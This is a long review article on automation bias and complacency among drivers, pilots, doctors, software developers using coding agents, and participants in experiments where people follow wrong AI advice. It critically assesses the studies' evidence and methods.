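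The most detailed evidence on alerts comes from 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla with the older software for a month. None had used partial automation before. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab recorded their driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which drivers let a reminder escalate fell by 64 per cent because they had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Around the alerts, they also spent more of their time looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel.

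The alerts clearly changed one behaviour, nudging the wheel. This may still have made driving somewhat safer, because one long lapse can be worse than several short ones. Suppose a hazard is visible for eight seconds. A driver who looks away once for 20 seconds can miss it entirely. If the same 20 seconds are split into four five-second lapses, and the driver watches the road for at least three seconds between them, the driver will always have at least three seconds to see the hazard. However, IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

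Volvo drivers also became less attentive in an earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In a later study of 29 Volvo drivers, two groups became more distracted during the month, but a third, whose cars had updated attention reminders, did not. The researchers could not credit the reminders for this difference, because the third group was distracted from the start and had been recruited differently from the first.

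Cameras that track a driver's eyes can miss distraction, though they should be harder to fool than a sensor in the wheel. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour. The board found that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset Ford's distraction timer, and that the camera couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. It partly blamed both crashes on over-reliance, though the second driver was also impaired and speeding.

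All three people who died in the Ford crashes were in other vehicles, and both Ford drivers had only minor injuries. Drivers have less incentive to watch the road when the harm falls mostly on other people.

Some drivers are far less attentive than a low error rate could justify. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that the safeguards against inattention can fail, but not how often, because people don't usually film drivers who stay awake.

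Complacency fits these records better than the alternatives do, though not perfectly. Drivers who matched their supervision to the system's reliability would take over on wet roads, where Tesla advised against using Autopilot, but in 145 crashes on such roads the drivers had not. However, NHTSA had no count of the drivers who did take over. Lost skill is unlikely to explain a change within four weeks in people who had driven for years, though it might matter after several years of using automation. To test whether drivers watch more closely where the system most often needs help, manufacturers could match recordings of drivers' eyes to those stretches of road. To test for lost skill, researchers could give long-term users a hazard test in a car with the automation switched off and compare them with similar people who had always driven by hand.

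Knowing more about an automated system doesn't necessarily keep a driver attentive. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

### Pilots of Airbus and Boeing aircraft

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers and are tested repeatedly by regulators, but they also misread automation. The two main manufacturers disagree on how much authority it should have. In normal operation, the computers on a modern Airbus block commands that would take the aircraft beyond certain limits, such as raising the nose so far that the wings stall and no longer produce enough lift. On Boeing's newer aircraft, the computers make such a command harder to give, but the pilot can override them by pulling harder.

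The designs also differ in what the pilots can see and feel. On most Airbus aircraft, the two pilots' sidesticks move independently, and the thrust levers stay still when the computer changes the engine power. Boeing links the two control columns, and its thrust levers move when the computer changes the power. Kahn and colleagues conclude that each approach has its own risks and that manufacturers need to apply one consistently and explain any departures from it.

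In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

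A stall warning sounded many times, but the crew never showed that they had understood it. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. French investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

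In July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high in clear weather. The captain at the controls, who was new to the 777, selected an automatic mode that would have made the aircraft climb. He then pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed, but he expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the aircraft hit a sea wall, and three passengers died.

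American investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew's handling of the approach and failure to watch the speed. They also criticized the complexity of the automatic controls, Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and recommended that the airline give its pilots more practice flying by hand.

In both accidents, the pilots had the authority to save the aircraft but misjudged what the automation was doing for them. Boeing's principle that the pilot has the final say did little to help a captain who thought the speed needed no decision. Two accidents cannot show which philosophy is safer, especially since neither resulted only from how authority was divided between pilot and automation.

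The Asiana captain had some reason to expect the autothrottle to control the speed, because it does so in most of its modes. But a glance at the speed takes about a second, and missing a low speed near the ground can be disastrous, so even a very reliable autothrottle would not justify leaving the speed unchecked. The failure may have been complacency, a wrong mental model or both. Loss of skill is harder to establish in either accident, because the Air France co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed and the Asiana captain was still learning the aircraft.

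Airlines have much better data for studying this than accident reports, because aircraft record every flight. An airline could compare how much each pilot flies by hand with how that pilot performs in a simulator when the automation fails without warning. Eye tracking would show which pilots never look at the falling airspeed, which is a monitoring problem, and which see it promptly but handle the aircraft badly and need practice.

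### Doctors who look for polyps

The most direct evidence on what happens when an aid is switched off comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

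The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 39 more patients.

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience, so three months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have destroyed their skill. They may instead have changed how they searched. For example, someone used to waiting for a box to appear may search less actively on days without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues use "deskilling" in their title, but they interpret the result more cautiously as a possible negative effect on doctors' behaviour.

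The result may also have had nothing to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and that trends over time, a different mix of patients or the season could explain the drop. The earlier period was mostly autumn and the later one mostly winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so they could not check whether detection fell that winter anyway.

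The consequences for patients are also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after. The small difference is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall or rise of almost half.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors over 5,013 procedures, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

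| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient differences, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI but returned to about their earlier level without it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep some of the benefit, but they found no lasting benefit and no loss of skill.

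The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the change after AI includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Since the software had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, they had little reason to start depending on it. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also interprets the evidence from colonoscopy as reassuring.

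The Polish design rules out warranted trust as a reason for a less careful search, because there is no output to trust on a day when the software is off. To distinguish a lazy habit from a lost skill, researchers could show the same doctors recorded procedures with known polyps and ask them to find as many as they can. If the doctors still did well on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in the clinic, the problem would be how they searched at work. If they did worse on both, they would probably have lost skill. The speed of recovery would also help distinguish the two, because a habit should change soon after the software goes away, while a lost skill should take practice to rebuild. Recovery might explain why the Norwegian doctors, who had months without AI, showed no clear decline, though nobody has tested this.

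### Software users and coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and act on the user's computer, for example by running commands and deleting files. Many ask permission before each risky step, so their makers have a log of millions of approvals, a kind of record that hospitals and carmakers usually lack.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic interprets these results as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and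 stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they are more watchful, but the interruption rate would probably rise even if they weren't. A new user can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, whereas someone who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught an error. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

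Some of the trust that expert users place in coding agents may well be warranted, because people who know the subject can give better instructions and so can safely delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that a typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions, and one from a novice to five. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise reached a verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for novices. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and code that passes its tests can still contain a security hole that nobody notices for months.

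The evidence for complacency is strongest when people answer one permission request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The company infers that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this. If five of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only those five would approve 99.5 per cent. Real users would reject 30, at least 25 of them safe, and could still approve all five dangerous ones.

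To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, and so could a reasonable inference from dozens of harmless requests that the next would be harmless too. Lost skill can't explain it, because nobody loses the ability to recognize a dangerous command within one session.

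The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Its automatic checker, which now approves or blocks actions by default for many users, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. A checker that blocked everything would have stopped 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands its checker wrongly blocked in that test.

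*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, suggests that developers who review code carefully often do not review the agent's actions as carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can still inspect the code after the agent finishes, but a command may delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

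Developers who were aware of the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use might lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. The survey cannot show which came first, and some developers may have learned about the risks because their own carelessness had caused a problem.

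In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. About a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents work, and instead reviewed the results afterwards. This can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but a later review can't prevent an agent from deleting a database.

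None of these records shows whether developers are losing the ability to find errors themselves. A company could test this by giving its developers a few faulty programs to review without AI every six months, and comparing heavy users of agents with light users who started at the same level. To distinguish warranted trust from complacency, it could also insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands into real projects at random times. If trust is warranted, developers should refuse more of these in projects where the agent has recently made mistakes, or where a mistake would do serious damage. If the refusal rate is equally low in all projects, they have probably stopped checking.

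## Experiments on how often people follow wrong outputs

Anthropic knew how many dangerous commands its testers approved because it had planted the commands itself. Such a count is seldom possible from ordinary records, because nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong and count how often people follow them. But most participants have only just learned the task and lose little by getting it wrong.

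### Early flight simulations

In one of the best-known early experiments, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants used a basic flight simulator, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants who flew without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the 80 participants were student volunteers, and that those with the computer had a much lower response rate than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

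The students could evidently do this job well by hand, so the aid had little to add. But professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots of highly automated aircraft feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing information they had expected but that wasn't there, as some of the Vincennes crew apparently did. An operator's account of an error is therefore weak evidence of what was on the display.

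In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what makes people stop checking automation. Participants did some flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. They caught fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This fits the attention account of complacency, because a period of low reliability prompts operators to check.

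Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describes a consistent pattern in which people made more errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. However, the varying system is also wrong more often, which gives people more reason to check it. If one system is right 90 per cent of the time and another alternates between 90 and 50 per cent, the second makes three times as many errors on average. To isolate the effect of constant accuracy, researchers need to compare the second system with one that is steadily right 70 per cent of the time.

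A higher rate of accepted errors does not by itself make an accurate system more dangerous overall. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and people accept 80 per cent of its errors, they follow 16 wrong outputs in every 1,000. They follow 80 in every 1,000 if the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time and they accept 40 per cent of its errors.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger group. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

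Ten test rounds followed. In each, a participant had 10 or 7 seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft and call it friendly or enemy. A "team member" then gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training
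- whether the advice was right or wrong.

In about one round in nine there was no advice and no chance to change the answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it contradicted the participant's first answer in half of those rounds, however skilled the participant was. If nearly all the changes were towards the advice, participants followed it in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

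Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed over 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. People deferred most to an adviser described as a fully trained human, but when the adviser was described as still in training, they preferred the algorithm.

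Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. Their model predicts that people at the bottom of the index would change 20 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for people at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

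The evidence for the top of that curve is limited, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions entirely right. About half the advice was correct, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that people with more AI background resisted wrong advice, rejected right advice, or both.

A more basic difficulty is that participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Many of them therefore had almost no basis for their first answer. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. If the adviser is right only half the time, following it doesn't lower her accuracy on average, but it does lower the accuracy of an operator who can identify aircraft.

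### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect the public to do this task differently from the junior military staff who would do it in practice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets training to become Army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

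They counted only AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature against a guide.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

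The two sets of rates for following wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the counted rounds, including the rounds, about half, in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, so they are a more useful measure of how often people follow wrong outputs. The model also adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

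The counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the similar figures for rejected advice, that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept a correct output. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections out of about 258 would mean that they refused about 89 per cent of it. The count much more likely includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Under that method, the figure cannot rise much above 50 per cent for any group, and a skilled group gets a high score because its first answers were right.

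If the cadets were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds. They accepted the correction in 29, so they would have rejected about half of the corrections. By the same calculation, the public rejected 80 per cent, or 67 per cent if 70 per cent of their first answers were right. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting right outputs as well as at rejecting wrong ones. These are rough estimates, however, and participants' accuracy may have changed between practice and test.

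The paper also gives two different sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, and does not explain the difference. Its tables of summary statistics give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Cadets changed their answers much less often in both sets, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

According to the text, cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as fully trained and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were almost identical for both. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system was reasonable, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a description of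 reliability, and doing so helps real operators only if the description is true.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting, high-stakes decisions and AI makes appropriate reliance more likely, though they say they cannot prove it. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but students were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, and people who want to become officers may already differ from other students in how they handle advice or how seriously they take a military exercise.

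The cadets were also much better at the task. A cadet who can see that an aircraft has enemy wing tips has a reason to reject advice that it is friendly, even without training on automation bias. In the 2022 survey, people who did well in practice changed their answers less often.

The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the adjustments hardly changed the gap between the groups. If half of the counted rounds had wrong advice, the unadjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, almost the same as the adjusted ones. Skill could still explain part of the gap, because a score from five pictures is a very noisy measure of skill, and adjusting for it removes only part of the effect of a real difference in ability. By a rough calculation, luck accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the public's practice scores and more than half of the variation in the cadets'.

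The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, but their knowledge of AI may not be what protected them. In the paper's model, a higher score did not significantly reduce the chance of following wrong advice. This is the paper's most direct evidence on whether AI knowledge helps, though the index is crude and a straight-line model could miss the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. West Point may also teach something useful that the index doesn't measure, such as the habit of checking a report before acting on it.

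The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. By May 2025 many students had probably seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public in 2022 agreed. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay does not matter, because the pictures had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. But the comparison group was young people who had been to university, not average people, and that group may have changed a great deal by 2025. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, while the cadets were 72 per cent male.

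A survey of American students at civilian universities in 2025 would have removed the differences in date and country. Comparing cadets in their first week with cadets about to graduate would also have helped, since both groups would have passed the same selection. A trial that assigns training at random would be more convincing than either comparison.

The experiment also measured only commission errors, because participants could not revise their answer when there was no advice. Training may affect omission errors differently. In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Even if West Point teaches cadets to resist wrong advice, they could still miss an aircraft the system never flags.

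### Time pressure and a wrong chatbot

The harder aircraft rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so they cannot show the effect of time pressure alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton business school, tested time pressure separately in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost €2.20 together, and the notebook costs €2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

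Participants could ask ChatGPT for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, two-thirds of the 359 participants had the chatbot. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

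The second figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Accuracy was about 14 points lower, at 31.5 per cent, when a chatbot was available but wrong, and 25 points higher, at 71.0 per cent, when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Some participants no doubt did so. But chatbots normally solve puzzles like these, and participants had no reason to suspect that somebody had instructed this one to fail half the time. Accepting its answer was sensible for anyone who would get fewer than half of the puzzles right alone.

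In the second experiment, 485 people did the puzzles either with no time limit or with 30 seconds for each.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed right answers when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong answers when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but they did not follow wrong answers more often. If anything, they used right ones less, perhaps because some ran out of time after asking. The limit had no statistically reliable effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

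Time pressure may still lead an air-defence crew to follow more wrong outputs. The participants chose whether to consult the chatbot, and doing so used some of their 30 seconds. A military operator usually gets the output without asking and may have no time to look at anything else. Participants also followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers even without a time limit, so there was less room for an increase.

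Money and feedback together had a clearer effect. In a third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore both fell, which is unusual. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the results don't show which of the two helped. Many operators never get such feedback, and an intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a report was right.

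This group followed 57.7 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, even with money at stake and repeated evidence that the chatbot was unreliable. This is better evidence of a real bias than the 79.8 per cent in the first experiment, where people could not learn how often the chatbot failed.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, although half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The aircraft experiments could not detect this reluctance to say "I don't know", because participants had to label each aircraft friendly or enemy. In a real control room, "I don't know" may be the most useful answer an operator can give, because it gives someone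 a reason to check again.

### Radiologists and tutors

The students and survey participants were mostly beginners, so we can't infer from their mistakes how experts behave. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

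| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. If the very experienced radiologists had simply been more sceptical of every suggestion, they would have rejected more of the right ones too. Wrong suggestions still often misled them, however. On these figures, they would have rated about 71 per cent of the last 40 cases correctly, compared with 70 per cent from copying every suggestion and about 62 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists.

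Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, an important limitation that they acknowledged. If the 12 cases were unusually hard, the radiologists might have got many of them wrong anyway. For example, the suggestions lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by about 35 percentage points if the group would have rated 80 per cent of the cases correctly alone, but by only about 15 if it would have rated 60 per cent correctly.

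A smaller study from 2026 included that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without AI, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71 per cent of those cancers alone and 39 per cent with the AI, a difference of four or five cancers. The readers' misses were omission errors, which the aircraft task could not measure.

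False alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly dismissed 39 per cent, up from 21 per cent without the AI. The tool displayed a score beside each mark, and showed marks scoring as low as 10 out of 100. Readers may have taken a low score as a sign that the mark was probably nothing, which would explain why false alarms made them more accurate.

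The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (steady looks at one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. Overall, they spent about a tenth less time looking, but detection fell by almost half. Inattention could still explain the fall in detection if readers looked much less at the tumour itself, which an average over the whole case might hide. Otherwise, readers probably saw many of the tumours and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. That would fit Alberdi et al.'s argument that such errors often come from how people weigh an output when they are uncertain.

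Experience had a different effect in a study of tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI gave them labels that were right 80 per cent of the time. When shown only the label, tutors misjudged 66.0 per cent of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for lay people. But tutors also misjudged 20.6 per cent of the cases the AI got right, compared with 13.4 per cent for lay people.

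Those two differences do not cancel out, because correct labels were four times as common as wrong ones. The tutors were 70.3 per cent accurate and the lay people 74.2 per cent, both below the AI's 80 per cent. The tutors' scepticism would have done more good than harm only if accepting a wrong label were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

Without the AI, the tutors did no better than the lay people, at 69.6 and 71.4 per cent. One reason may be that everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise, which gave the lay people the rules they needed. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. They seem to have been as confident as experts without being better at this task. They used the AI less whether it was right or wrong, whereas the most experienced radiologists resisted it mainly when it was wrong.

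The evidence on raw ability is also mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, test scores did not predict how often people followed the chatbot's advice.

### When the person is better than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers a broader explanation of when human judgement helps. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. It expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

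Unlike Skitka's students, people with an AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But on average they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone had outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which researchers used the same interface and a similar AI for different tasks.

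| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If we assume, for illustration, that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, then when only one of the two was right, participants would have ended up with the right answer about 86 per cent of the time for birds and 60 per cent for hotel reviews. Under the same assumption, always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of those hotel review cases.

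This helps explain why the tutors, who were less accurate than the AI, lost accuracy by overruling it. It may also explain why the type of participant made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. A professional title is a poor guide to whether someone is better than a given system at a given task. A radiologist, for example, might be more accurate than the software on one kind of image and less accurate on another.

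The type of task also mattered. When choosing between fixed options, as most operators in this field do, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results, and the gain by itself could be due to chance.

The researchers compared different tasks and did not randomly assign people's skill levels, so the split may partly reflect other differences between the tasks. The results also varied widely, and much of that variation is unexplained. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they involved much weaker systems than people use now. A doctor who outperforms her software this year could improve its results by overruling it, but after the next update, overruling it could make them worse even if she is as skilled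 as before.

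## Experiments that train people before they use a system

To find out whether training explains results like the West Point cadets', researchers have to train some people and not others, then compare how both groups use the same system. Governments have already written such training into law and policy. The trials support some of what governments ask for, but general warnings that a system can be wrong work poorly.

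### What governments ask for

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain a non-binding agreement that the United States developed that year. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, worked on its text. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements about its use and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Steene and Jenks write that people who understand a system will be less prone to automation bias, but they cite no experiment for this.

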